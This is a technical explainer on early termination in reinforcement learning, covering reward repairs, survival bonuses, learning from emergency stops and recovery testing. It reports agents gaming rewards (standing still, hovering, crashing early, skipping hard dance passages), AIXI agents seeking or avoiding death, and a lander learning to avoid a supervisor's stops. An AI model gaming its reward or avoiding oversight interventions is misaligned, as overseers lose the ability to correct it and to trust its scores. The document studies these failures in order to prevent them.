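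Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by having the discriminator score the absorbing state as well. Whenever an episode terminates in the expert's or the policy's data, they add a step into that state and another from the state to itself. An extra input marks the absorbing state, and its other inputs are all zero. If the expert's episodes end at a goal, the absorbing state resembles expert behaviour and earns a reward. When falling ends the episode and the expert never falls, only the policy's data contain the state, so its reward is low.

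The return from the last real step T becomes

r_T + γr_a/(1 − γ)

where r_a is the learned reward of the absorbing state. The value estimate can build up the second term gradually, through ordinary bootstrapping. Paying the whole amount at termination is mathematically equivalent, but Kostrikov and colleagues found it much less stable. At γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies r_a by 99, so small fluctuations in the discriminator turn into large ones in the return, which may be the reason.

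They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward and no repair, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With the repair, it learned quickly even though the demonstrations were noisy.

A problem remains for tasks that can end in success or failure. Every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so a crash earns the same later reward as reaching the goal, and the discriminator can penalise only the steps before the crash. If r_a is 1, the later reward is worth 99, and crashing early could be a quick way to get it. Separate markers for success and failure should fix this, because the failure marker would never appear in the expert's data.

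### Death in a theory of ideal agents

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this result for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. The probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. They prove that, for an agent maximising expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where every reward is zero.

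Certain death is therefore worth 0, however the designer scales the other rewards. For an agent that knows its environment, the consequences are simple:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain death, provided that it has an alternative worth more than zero.
- If rewards are always negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available.

Subtracting 1 from every reward shifts the range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, which turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. The subtraction would change nothing if the designer modelled death explicitly and lowered its reward from 0 to −1 along with the rest. Modelling death this way is the same idea as giving the absorbing state its own reward.

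Martin and colleagues tentatively propose a safety device based on this. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence, and nobody would need to define or enforce a forbidden threshold. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to design a relatively safe way for it to end itself. An agent that can easily end itself might also never become useful, just as the car in the driving example learns to hit the wall long before it can drive.

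Their results for agents that must learn about their environment complicate the proposal further. AIXI can never observe its own death, so each time it survives a real risk, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe. In the limit, it assigns zero probability to dying on the path it follows, though it may still expect other actions to be fatal. An agent that sought death and survived several uncertain attempts might therefore come to expect further attempts to fail.

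### What the repairs cost

Practical repairs are all meant to make crashing immediately worse for the policy than trying to drive and failing. The table applies five of them to the driving example, with a crash penalty of 1 unless otherwise stated.

| Repair | Arrives at step 50 | Runs out of time | Crashes at once | Crashes at step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Add 0.1 to every step | 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
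| Clip step rewards at zero | 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Crash penalty of 6 | 5 | −5 | −6 | −10 |
| Charge the remaining time | 5 | −5 | −6 | −6 |
| Always run 50 steps | 5 | −5 | −6 | −6 |

**Positive offsets** are the easiest to add and are still in use. *Robot Crash Course* (2025), which trains a robot to fall softly into a chosen pose, lists a "positive offset" among its reward terms. Offsets weaken the incentive to finish quickly. With an offset of 0.1, the car earns 10 whether it arrives after 50 steps or, given a longer limit, after 200. With an offset of 0.3 and a limit of 200 steps, driving in circles earns 40, while arriving at step 50 earns only 20. An offset just above 0.08 keeps some time pressure, because it makes the total penalty for a failed attempt smaller than the crash penalty but still leaves a penalty of nearly 0.02 per step.

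Clipping rewards at zero leaves positive rewards unchanged but makes all negative ones zero. The documentation for the driving simulator MetaDrive, *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, describes an environment that clips by default. The car gains a point per metre of progress and loses up to half a point for being off the reference path. If it advances 0.3 m in a step and points the right way, its reward reaches zero at 2.4 m from the path. From 2.4 m to the 4 m limit, where the episode ends, drifting further out does not lower the reward for that step.

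Clipping can also reward a car that makes no net progress. Driving a metre forwards and a metre back would earn 0 without clipping and 1 with it. MetaDrive's code applies the crash penalties after clipping, whereas clipping the total would remove them.

The parkour robot of Chane-Sane and colleagues receives a reward equal to its speed in the commanded direction, plus a survival bonus. The bonus keeps the total from going negative unless the robot moves backward faster than half a metre per second, so clipping negative rewards removes little.

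**A larger terminal penalty** preserves the time pressure. It has to exceed the total time penalty for the longest failed attempt, which is 5 here and would be 20 with a limit of 200 steps. But however large the terminal penalty is, a crash at step 40 still returns 4 less than an immediate one, so an untrained car that is going to crash anyway earns more by crashing sooner.

Very large penalties do not reliably solve the problem either. In Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues made the penalty for dying on Level 1 about 15,000 points larger than the agents' best scores, so that dying could never be worthwhile. Deaths became much rarer but did not appear to be falling toward zero, and at random times the agent got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly.

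In Pong, where the forbidden event was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, they attributed the persistent violations to forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid an event seldom experiences it, so the network gradually loses what it learned. Even after an agent mastered the game, its probability of taking a forbidden action varied, at times reaching 0.3.

A penalty that reflects the real harm of a crash would be larger still. On a 5 km route, with parking worth 0, the driving example would need a penalty of about 100,000 to make parking score higher than driving for cars that crash more than once per 100,000 km. With that penalty, a learner that still crashes often would do best not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. If there is also a time penalty, a small early crash penalty leads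 the car to drive into the wall. The schedule therefore works better with a starting policy that can already drive, which they also suggest.

**Charging the remaining time** means subtracting 0.1 × (50 − t) when the car crashes at step t, on top of the crash penalty. The total penalty for an episode that crashes is then the same whenever the crash happens, and always 1 more than for an episode that runs out of time. The charge should apply only to failures, because applying it at the goal would cancel the advantage of arriving early. Since the charge depends on the time step, the policy and the value estimate need the remaining time as an input. Without a time limit, the charge is the same at every step.

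Kostrikov and colleagues found this kind of one-time reward at termination unstable, but their r_a was an estimate that changed during training, while here the designer knows the penalty per step. The calculation is harder when the step penalties depend on effort or contact, because the designer has to guess how much more penalty a fallen robot would have accumulated. A guess that is too low leaves some incentive to fall.

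**Fixed-length episodes** don't require this guess. The wrecked car stays where it is and keeps losing 0.1 per step until step 50. But a crash at step 5 leaves 90% of the episode to simulate, which takes computing time for little benefit. A body that can still move after failing may also learn to collect reward while on the floor, as the animated characters did without early termination.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the agent a "Done" action and adds the same action to the end of each demonstration, so that not every episode has to run to its maximum length. Training became significantly faster because the same number of simulated steps covered more episodes. But the agent can use Done to end an episode at any time, so the action is safe only with a reward that does not favour ending early.

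Some tasks need long episodes anyway. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), the robot has to make contact with the ground, so collisions do not end the episode. It ends only when joint or base velocities are excessive, and reward terms penalise hard impacts. The robot cannot escape those penalties by hitting the ground, but if its total reward were negative, it could still escape them by moving fast enough to end the episode.

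## When the policy avoids termination at the expense of the task

When a policy expects positive rewards, it has an incentive to prolong the episode rather than crash on purpose. If attempting the task risks ending the episode, the policy may earn more by never attempting it. For example, a walker may learn to stand still, and a drone may learn to hover in place.

### Standing still for a thousand steps

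Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) encountered this problem with a simple learning method in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their method runs one episode with a small random change added to the policy's parameters and another with the same change subtracted. It repeats this for many random changes and moves the parameters towards the versions that earned more reward. The method doesn't use value estimates, so a termination flag has no learning target to reduce. But a policy that falls still loses the rewards from all the steps it never reaches.

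The simulated humanoid in these tests receives a survival bonus of 5 per step. Standing still for 1,000 steps earns it 5,000 minus a small effort penalty. Suppose a changed version of the policy lunges forward and falls after 100 steps. It collects only 500 in bonuses, so the lunge would have to earn another 45 per step to match standing still. Without the bonus, standing still earns slightly less than zero, and a lunge is better if its reward for speed exceeds its effort penalty.

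When the training reward included the bonuses, the search found policies that stood still for the whole episode. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonuses during training and added them back when computing test scores. The best humanoid policies then scored more than 11,500 on average.

Removing the bonus worked less well for Reda and colleagues, whose walker learned to fall forward. The algorithm may explain part of the difference. Mania and colleagues suspect that designers added the bonuses to help policies that choose their actions partly at random, because the randomness keeps such a policy moving. Their own policies were deterministic and could stand still. The body may matter too. Over 100 random seeds, the search without the bonus succeeded about 70% of the time on most bodies but only 20% on Walker2D, which Reda and colleagues used.

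The bonus also made published results hard to interpret. One earlier study counted the humanoid as trained once it scored 2,500, and another used 5,280. A humanoid reaches 2,500 by standing still for about half an episode, and one that stands until the end and then topples forward can score above 5,000. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 instead.

### When hovering is the best policy

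For a walker, standing still is a poor solution, and better exploration could find a better one. The problem is more serious if reaching the goal also ends the episode, because the agent then loses its future bonuses when it succeeds as well as when it fails.

Suppose a drone receives a bonus b for every step in the air. An attempt to land succeeds with probability p and earns 100. Otherwise the drone crashes and loses 100. The episode ends either way. If the descent itself takes negligible time, landing is better than hovering forever when

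100p − 100(1 − p) > b/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.1, the drone should try to land if it would succeed more than 55% of the time. With a bonus of 0.5, it needs a success rate above 75%. With a bonus of 1, landing is only as good as hovering even if the drone never crashes. With a larger bonus, hovering is the best policy, so more training makes the drone better at hovering.

The designer can fix this by adding the lost bonuses to the reward for a successful landing. With a bonus of 1, this raises the landing reward from 100 to 200, and the drone should then attempt a landing once its success rate exceeds two thirds. Lowering the bonus also works, as long as it doesn't lead the drone to crash early to escape other penalties.

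### A lander that never lands

Hovering can be attractive even without a survival bonus if the learner's only signal is an emergency stop. *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026; another version is titled *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*) starts from a policy that already performs the task with some success. A supervisor watches the policy and presses a stop button when something goes wrong. The learner never sees the task's true reward, only −1 for a stop and 0 for every other step.

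The highest possible return is therefore 0, and every policy that never triggers a stop achieves it. If the supervisor stops a spacecraft only when it descends too fast, then landing slowly, hovering and flying away all earn a return of 0, so the agent has no incentive to land.

During training, the lander gets a higher return by hovering than by attempting to land, unless its landings are perfect, in which case the returns are equal. For example, if the supervisor stops 5% of landing attempts, attempting to land returns about −0.05 on average, ignoring discounting, while hovering returns 0.

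How much an agent can learn from being stopped depends on what the supervisor objects to. Pronovost and colleagues describe three robots that need correcting: one is about to hit a wall, one is safe but on the wrong path, and one is stuck in a place that a successful robot would also pass through. A human might stop only one or two of them. In some of their tests, the simulated supervisor stops any action whose expected return is more than a set amount below that of the best action. As that amount shrinks towards zero, avoiding stops becomes equivalent to acting as the expert would.

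For the lander, they used simpler rules in Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task. They recorded an expert policy's flights, marked ranges of position and speed that the expert never entered, and stopped the learner whenever it entered one. They then compared training on the stops alone with their own method, *RIFT*, which also penalises departures from the starting policy:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − ω × KL(π, π₀))]

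Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and KL measures how far apart their action probabilities are in the current state. The weight ω sets how strongly training keeps the new policy close to the starting one. If ω is zero, the policy is trained on stops alone.

Both methods learned to avoid stops, but the policies trained on stops alone did so by staying away from the ground, while RIFT reached the landing area. With the stop rule based on vertical speed, training on stops alone also produced noticeably different behaviour between runs, as expected when many policies earn the same return. RIFT still crashed in some cases under the rule based on horizontal position, which did not cover hitting the ground.

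RIFT works because the starting policy supplies information that the stops lack. With a randomly initialised starting policy, RIFT did worse than training on stops alone. It also gave no meaningful improvement when the starting policy had learned only from stops, even though that policy already succeeded about half the time.

Missed stops lowered RIFT's success rate much less than unnecessary ones. When the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time, while the success rate of training on stops alone fell from 66% to 20%. When unnecessary stops interrupted 99% of otherwise successful episodes, RIFT's success rate dropped to 61%. A missed stop only weakens the penalty, whereas an unnecessary one ends the episode before the learner can see what would have come next, such as the touchdown.

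Pronovost and colleagues also derive a condition under which a small penalty for stops moves a policy closer to the expert's:

Σ φ(s, a) × [μ(s, a) − μ*(s, a)] > 0

where φ(s, a) is the probability of a stop after action a in state s, and μ and μ* are the shares of time that the learner and the expert spend on that combination. Stops help if they fall mainly on behaviour that the learner shows more often than the expert. A hovering lander spends nearly all its time high above the pad, where an expert spends only a moment. A supervisor who also stopped long hovers would therefore provide the missing information. In practice, a supervisor should be ready to stop a robot for doing nothing as well as for doing something dangerous.

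A supervisor who takes over the controls provides more information than one who only presses a stop button. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robots in dexterous manipulation, penalises the robot's steps just before a takeover, which would also be possible with a stop alone. It also uses the human's actions during the takeover as examples to imitate, which a stop would not provide.

### Termination when every reward is zero

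The zero-reward experiment, in which treating stops as terminations was enough to make a policy avoid them, also used RIFT on Lunar Lander. With no reward to learn from, the policy should have stayed as it started. Instead, the intervention rate fell and the landing success rate collapsed.

The RIFT objective alone does not explain this result. The implicit penalty for termination is γV(s′), and with zero rewards, V(s′) would be zero under that objective. A policy that copies the starting policy earns no reward and incurs no KL penalty, so continuing is worth 0, the same as stopping.

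Pronovost and colleagues explain that termination prevents the policy from collecting the other terms in the objective, but they do not say which term matters most. It may be the reward for acting randomly that is built into SAC, the learning algorithm they used, or the term that keeps the policy close to the starting policy, ω × log π₀(a|s). They approximate π₀ by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, whose density at the centre is about 8. The logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so if the code keeps this constant, copying the starting policy earns a small positive amount on every step.

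With ω = 0.001 and the lander's two engine controls, the accidental survival bonus is about 0.004 per step, or a discounted total of about 0.4 over an infinite future at γ = 0.99. Shifting one control by 0.1 from the starting policy, on a scale from −1 to 1, adds a penalty of only 0.002 per step. The bonus could therefore outweigh this penalty, which was meant to preserve the lander's skill.

Pronovost and colleagues address the problem by recording each stop as a truncation. When the usual penalty for stops is in force, this changes the learning target for a stopped step from −1 to −1 + γV(s′).

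The experiment shows that setting the termination flag when a supervisor stops an agent can teach the policy to avoid being stopped, even if the designer attaches no penalty to stops. The lander learned to keep away from the states in which stops occurred. It could not disable the button and had no model of the supervisor, so the experiment does not show an agent resisting a stop. The supervisor was also a program that followed a fixed rule, whereas a person watching a lander hover would probably change the rule. The result covers only stops during training, not switching off a policy after training has finished.

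### Learning what a passenger dislikes

A human supervisor may also react to several small annoyances instead of one clear failure. A passenger who tolerates one sharp lane change may ask to get out after the fifth. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model such an observer. Each action has a cost that the agent cannot see, and the probability of a stop at any step depends on the accumulated cost C:

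ρ(C) = 1/(1 + exp(b − C))

where b sets the observer's patience. With b = 5, the probability of a stop is 0.7% per step when the agent has accumulated no cost, 12% at a cost of 3, and 50% at a cost of 5. Costs can be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

The agent observes only whether a stop occurs, so it estimates the costs by finding the ones that make the observed stops most likely. It scores each guess by adding log(1 − ρ) for every step without a stop and log ρ for the step with the stop, where ρ is the probability of a stop at that step under the guess. Steps without a stop are therefore informative too. If a car changes lanes four times and drives on for another minute, lane changes probably have a low cost.

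For an idealised version with finitely many states, Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action in a given state shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The costs are hard to estimate when ρ is close to 0 or 1, because an extra unit of cost then hardly changes the chance of termination.

Their practical algorithm, *TermPG*, trains three neural networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest of the three estimates. An action that the networks disagree about therefore looks cheap, and the agent keeps trying it until the evidence is clearer. The running total of estimated cost becomes an extra input to the policy. It also takes the place of a fixed discount factor:

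value now = r + (1 − ρ(C)) × expected value of the next state

The factor 1 − ρ(C) works much like CaT's 1 − δ, except that the algorithm learns ρ from stops and leaves the current reward unchanged.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested TermPG in a driving game called *Backseat Driver*, in which a car on a five-lane road earns reward for overtaking. In one version, the passenger dislikes the coins lying on the road. The agent observes the coins, and collecting them carries no penalty but raises the chance that the passenger ends the ride. For the other version, five people watched recorded driving and marked where they would have ended the ride because of "continual discomfort". A model trained on 512 of these stops then simulated the passenger. The table gives the average reward, without penalties, over five random seeds.

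| Method | Coins | Model of human stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Ordinary, with a fixed penalty per stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG, with a fixed penalty per stop | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| TermPG, with a penalty for estimated cost | 6.0 | 11.8 |

In the coin version, TermPG earned about 47% more than the best ordinary method. The paper's text describes this as a doubling of the reward, but its table does not support that. With the model of human stops, plain TermPG beat the fixed penalty by less than the spread between seeds. Replacing the changing discount factor with a fixed one lowered TermPG's reward to 6.9 and 5.9, so much of the benefit seems to come from estimating how long the ride will last.

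Adding explicit penalties to TermPG had mixed effects. The penalty for estimated cost gave the best result with the human model but a poor one with the coins. In a small version of the Atari game Breakout, this penalty cut the reward from 8.2 to 2.3, and a fixed penalty for each termination cut it to 5.1. The agent already loses its future reward when an episode ends early, so an additional penalty may make it too cautious to play well.

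Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination does not conflict with earning reward, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This holds for their car, which earns reward only by overtaking and so gains nothing from a longer ride unless it overtakes. The argument fails for a lander trained only on terminations, which can survive indefinitely without doing the task.

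### When emergency stops help

Early termination can speed up learning considerably when the agent also receives the task reward. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) end an episode whenever the agent leaves a *support set*, the states that an expert is likely to visit. A supervisor can enforce this set by pressing a button, or an algorithm can build it from recordings, such as videos, that show the expert's states but not its actions.

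The algorithm estimates how often the expert visits each state. If 3 of 100 recordings pass through a doorway, the estimated probability of visiting it is 0.03. The algorithm then removes the least-visited states one by one, as long as their probabilities add up to no more than an allowance ξ. During training, entering a removed state ends the episode with no further reward.

If the expert never visits the removed states, the best policy within the remaining states earns at least as much as the expert. If the expert visits the removed states with total probability at most ξ, that policy earns at most ξH less than the expert, where H is the episode length and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. For a 100-step episode and ξ = 0.01, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 100.

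With probabilities estimated from recordings, the guarantee becomes much weaker. The loss is then at most (ξ + ε)H with probability at least

1 − |S| × exp(−2ε²n/|S|²)

where n is the number of recordings and |S| the number of states. For a grid of 64 states and ε = 0.1, a guarantee at the 95% level would take nearly 1.5 million recordings. Ainsworth and colleagues report that in practice the method is fairly insensitive to the number of recordings and to the quality of the expert.

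One test by Ainsworth and colleagues uses a frozen lake where the agent often slips sideways and can fall into holes. An agent in a hole has only a 1% chance of escaping at each step, so it would spend about 100 steps there on average. Ending the episode saves those steps. In 100 trials with each of two learning algorithms, early termination made learning much faster and lowered the final reward only slightly. The researchers suggest recovering the lost reward by continuing to train in the full environment once the agent has learned the basics.

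The lander and the frozen lake used similar stopping rules, which excluded states that an expert did not visit, but their rewards were the main difference. On the lake, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for waiting somewhere safe, so avoiding stops helps only if it then reaches the goal. The lander that was trained on stops alone received no reward for landing.

The support set itself cannot discourage waiting. It contains the starting states, because the expert begins every episode in one, so an agent can remain there without triggering a stop. Ainsworth and colleagues mention support sets that also depend on the time or the number of visits. A time-dependent set would stop an agent that was still at the start when the expert would have been halfway to the goal.

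Rewarding survival is safe if the agent can survive only by doing the task. The spacetime bounds of Ma and colleagues also meet this condition, because they move with the dancer.

### What termination gives away about the task

Termination can also mislead a researcher who infers the reward function from people's choices between clips (*preference learning*) or from demonstrations, as in imitation learning. In both cases, the agent is supposed to learn the task from people, but if the episode ends whenever the robot falls, the agent can learn part of the task from the environment.

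Suppose people compare clips of a hopper, all of the same length, and the algorithm infers a reward function that is mostly noise around an average of 1 per step. The hopper learns to stay upright because falling ends the positive rewards, and it may look as though people taught it to balance. If the same noise had an average of −1, the hopper would learn to fall. Both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, because the clips are the same length. Kostrikov and colleagues' hopper, which they trained on a constant reward, shows how much an agent can learn this way.

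The usual remedy is to give every episode the same length. When the robot falls, the simulation continues until the time limit, or the robot stands up again within the same episode and the learner receives no termination flag. A constant added to every reward then no longer affects which policy is best. The learner has to find out that falling is bad from people's comparisons of clips, so some of those clips must show the robot lying on the floor. In imitation learning, states where the robot is on the floor appear in the policy's data but not in the expert's, so the algorithm can learn to avoid them.

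Truncating at the fall would avoid simulating fallen robots, but the people comparing clips would then never see a robot on the floor.

A designer who only wants a working robot has no reason to hide the information that termination gives the agent about the task. Ainsworth and colleagues deliberately end episodes to convey what an expert knows. This information matters when a researcher claims that an agent learned a task from preferences or demonstrations. A simple control is to train the same agent in the same environment with a constant reward of 1 per step. If it scores nearly as well as the agent that learned from people, most of the score came from the termination condition.

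## Testing a policy trained with early termination

Designers usually judge a training run by its return, average episode length and success rate. All three depend on the termination rule and survival bonus as well as the policy, so they can't be compared between runs that used different rules or bonuses.

### Scoring every policy under one rule

Suppose two policies, a runner and a stander, control the same simulated walker for up to 1,000 steps. The runner earns 3 per step for speed, leans more than 20 degrees forward at step 100, and falls at step 400. The stander never moves and earns nothing for speed. The table gives each policy's episode length, then its undiscounted return.

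| Episode ends at | Survival bonus | Runner | Stander |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fall | 0 | 400; 1,200 | 1,000; 0 |
| A fall | 1 | 400; 1,600 | 1,000; 1,000 |
| A fall | 5 | 400; 3,200 | 1,000; 5,000 |
| A lean of 20 degrees | 1 | 100; 400 | 1,000; 1,000 |

The runner has the higher return in the first two rows and the stander has the higher return in the last two, although neither policy has changed. Ranking the policies by success rate has a similar problem, because the result depends on how success is defined. If success means lasting until the time limit, the stander always succeeds and the runner never does. If it means covering ten metres, the runner probably succeeds more often.

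Honda and colleagues saw a similar reversal on their real track. They tested each controller twice, once letting it recover from collisions and keep driving, and once ending the episode at the first collision. A model-based controller that does no learning averaged a return of 1.7 in the first test and 8.6 in the second. A policy trained with collisions as terminations averaged 3.9 and 2.2, though with only ten episodes per test, its lead in the first test is well within the spread. Their own method averaged 68 and 73.

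A fair comparison therefore runs every policy from the same starting states, for the same number of steps, and without the survival bonus. Where the simulator allows it, termination should be off, as it was in DeepMimic's final test. For Walker2D, Gymnasium's documentation lists a setting for each:

```
env = gym.make("Walker2d-v5",
               terminate_when_unhealthy=False,
               healthy_reward=0)
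```

Only the 1,000-step limit now ends an episode, so the test script has to detect falls itself, and it needs a definition of a fall to do so. The standard Half-Cheetah has no built-in definition because it never terminates, so *SafeExplorer* had to add a condition before it could count falls.

Sometimes a test can't continue after a failure, because the simulation becomes unstable or a real robot would break. The tester can then apply the same strict rule to every policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, 2026) train wheeled robots that may collide several times in one episode. In their tests, any collision ends the trial and counts as a failure, however the policy was trained.

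A test should report task success and the violation rate separately, and measure the violation rate over full-length episodes. If a robot exceeds a torque limit at step 100 and never gets back under it, a test that stops at the first violation records one violation in 100 steps, or 1%. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, the rate is 90%. The time to the first failure is also worth reporting because it doesn't depend on how the simulator treats a fallen robot.

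For policies that learn from demonstrations or preferences, fixed-length episodes matter during training as well. Several algorithms in imitation, a software library for such methods, raise an error by default when trained on episodes of variable length. According to its documentation, an exception is acceptable when the termination condition is trivial and the task is hard, such as ending the episode if a robot falls over while solving a Rubik's cube, but researchers should still disclose the condition.

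### Starting from unfamiliar states

A policy can do well under a common termination rule and still depend on starting in a pose like those it saw in training. Reda and colleagues measured this by widening the range of initial joint angles. Their simulator normally draws each angle from a narrow range around zero. They trained some policies from these narrow starts and others from wider ranges, up to the full travel of each joint, then tested both from the wider starts. The table gives the average test reward for Walker2D.

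| Share of each joint's range used for starts | Trained on matching starts | Trained on narrow starts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| 50% | 1,793 | 199 |
| 70% | 1,256 | 61 |
| 100% | 585 | 9.8 |

The walker scored 2,459 from the narrow starts it was trained on, but only 9.8 from the wider ones. Part of that drop reflects a harder test, because some of the widest starts presumably make a fall unavoidable. The policy trained on starts that match the test scores 585 on the same test, so the gap between 585 and 9.8 is a better measure of what the narrow training left out.

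This experiment varies the starting states, so it does not isolate the effect of termination. Termination probably contributes, since it cuts off practice in the states that follow a mistake, a problem called limited state visitation. Results from the other bodies don't show whether it does. Half-Cheetah, which has no termination for falls, lost nothing from training on narrow starts. It scored 2,118 when tested from the widest starts, compared with 2,002 when it was also trained on them. But Reda and colleagues point out that this body is stable on the ground and soon settles into similar states wherever it begins.

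A direct test would train four policies, one for each combination of narrow or wide starting states and termination on or off, and run them all from the same wide set of starting states. If termination is part of the problem, turning it off in training should help the policy trained from narrow starting states more than the one trained from wide ones.

Without retraining the policy, a tester can estimate when it loses control before a fall. The simulator saves the states 10, 25 and 50 steps before each fall and restarts the policy from them with small random changes. If the policy nearly always falls from 25 steps back but seldom from 50, it loses control somewhere in between. If another policy recovers from the same states, the falls were avoidable.

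### What happens after a failure

If every training episode ends when the torso touches the ground, the training data contain no actions taken on the ground. The network still produces joint commands for a fallen robot, but training has never corrected them. Whether this matters depends on the robot's job. A robot that works alone needs to get up, while one with an operator nearby may only need to lie still.

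The most direct remedy is to start some episodes on the ground. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to make a 64.5 kg humanoid walk, run and get up. Half of their simulated robots began in poses from recorded get-up motions, ranging from lying down to nearly upright. The reward also favoured movements that resembled recordings of people. Without this part of the reward, the robot followed speed commands more accurately than any other version but got up in none of 1,250 trials, while the full method succeeded in 96.8%. Starting on the ground was not enough for the robot to learn to stand up, and it also needed the reward for resembling the recordings.

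Another form of help was an upward pull on the robot's head, which the training program withdrew as the robot improved. Without the pull, the success rate first passed 80% after about 16,900 rounds of training. With an initial pull of 400 newtons, the robot needed no help after about 1,900 rounds. Each result comes from a single training run.

The second remedy is to add a separate recovery policy, which leaves the main policy and its termination rule unchanged. *Fingers as Legs* (2026) describes a robot hand that crawls on its fingers. Its recovery policy trained in 20-second episodes that began with the hand on its side and had no early termination. In simulation, this policy righted the hand after 28 of 32 falls, in a median time of 6.1 seconds. In the other four, the detector for the upright position never responded. Tests should therefore cover both the policies and the switch between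 them.

The designer also has to decide how heavily to penalize the main policy for a failure that another controller will repair. In one of Honda and colleagues' simulated courses, recovery from a collision took 38 steps on average. The termination flag removes all the later value, while treating the recovery as a single ordinary step removes only 1%. Discounting for the actual delay multiplies the later value by 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68, removing roughly a third. In tests on that course, policies trained with the termination flag collided in 70% of episodes, those trained with the single-step treatment in 100%, and those trained with the delay discount in 3%. The last figure was 50% without the running average that Honda and colleagues' method subtracts from the rewards.

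The third remedy stops reward credit at a failure without resetting the simulator. Wang and colleagues set the termination flag at every collision, so later reward never offsets the crash, but the robot stays where it is and tries again. The simulator resets only after a set number of collisions. Averaged over ten training runs, robots trained with a limit of two collisions reached their goal in 80% of tests in an unfamiliar layout, compared with 74% for robots trained with a reset at every collision.

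This gives the robot more practice among obstacles, but little practice backing away from one. Wang and colleagues exclude the first collision-free step after each crash from the training data, because their tests never continue past a collision. A designer who wants a walker to get up after a fall should keep the equivalent steps and set the termination flag only on the step in which the walker falls. If the flag stays on for every step on the ground, the target for each of those steps is only the immediate reward, so the walker gets no credit for standing up.

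### A humanoid that gets time to recover

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stubborn*, build time for recovery into the termination rule. They train a humanoid with 29 joints to follow recorded movements such as dances. The episode ends with a probability of 0.005 at each step where the error in the robot's base exceeds 25 cm in height or 90 degrees in orientation. At 50 steps a second, a robot that stays beyond these limits has an average of four seconds to get up before the episode ends. The probability doesn't grow with the size of the error, so this is not graded termination, and the simulator actually resets.

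The method has no special reward for getting up, but a fallen robot that stands can go back to following the recording, which earns reward. With γ = 0.99, a lasting violation shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 67, so most of that later reward still counts.

Yang and colleagues compared this rule with a version without it and with a fixed window, which ends the episode after 200 consecutive steps beyond the limits. They gave each policy 40 strong pushes during one dance, ten in each of four directions. They counted a recovery if the robot was following the dance again, with its tracking error below a threshold, within 1,000 steps.

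| Training rule | Recovered to within 0.15 m | Recovered to within 0.25 m |
|---|---|---|
| Without random termination | 55% | 62.5% |
| Random termination, 0.5% per step | 90% | 100% |
| Fixed window of 200 steps | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Both rules that allow time for recovery did far better than the version that allows none. They differ from each other by at most three pushes out of 40, which is too small a difference to rank them. The test also counts a robot as recovered whether it staggers and stays on its feet or falls and gets up, so it doesn't measure those two abilities separately.

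In recordings of the fixed-window policy, the robot sometimes stood still through a difficult passage of the dance, then joined in again afterwards. This didn't lower the success rates, because skipping the passage never ended the episode as long as the robot returned within the limits before the 200 steps ran out. Yang and colleagues conclude that a high recovery rate doesn't show that the robot followed the movement in between.

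Removing termination at the limits altogether had a similar effect. The average error in body position rose from 48.9 to 56.3 mm, while the error in joint angles fell to the lowest of any setting. In the recordings, this policy seemed to perform easier movements rather than the difficult parts of the dance, but a tester who looked only at joint angles would have chosen it.

### Measuring recovery

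Fu and colleagues use two tests to separate the abilities that a push test combines. In the first, the robot starts from a settled pose on the ground and must stand up within five seconds and stay up for another half second. In the second, a push knocks the robot down while it is moving, and it must stand up and return to the commanded speed. Neither test uses resets, early termination or the upward pull, and every trial counts towards the success rate.

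Tests also need varied starting poses and surroundings. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports that one humanoid, using its manufacturer's controller, could get up only from its back and on flat ground. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that has fallen under a table, where trying to stand too soon can make the obstruction worse.

On real hardware, the measured recovery rate depends on how the tester counts trials that a safety system cut short. Fu and colleagues kicked their standing robot 47 times. It stayed up five times and fell and recovered 34 times, and in the other eight trials the hardware's protection shut the policy off immediately. The policy recovered from all 34 falls in which it kept control. If the shutdowns count as failures, the rate is 34 out of 42, or 81%, which is more relevant to someone who needs the robot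 to get up unaided.

### From symptom to cause

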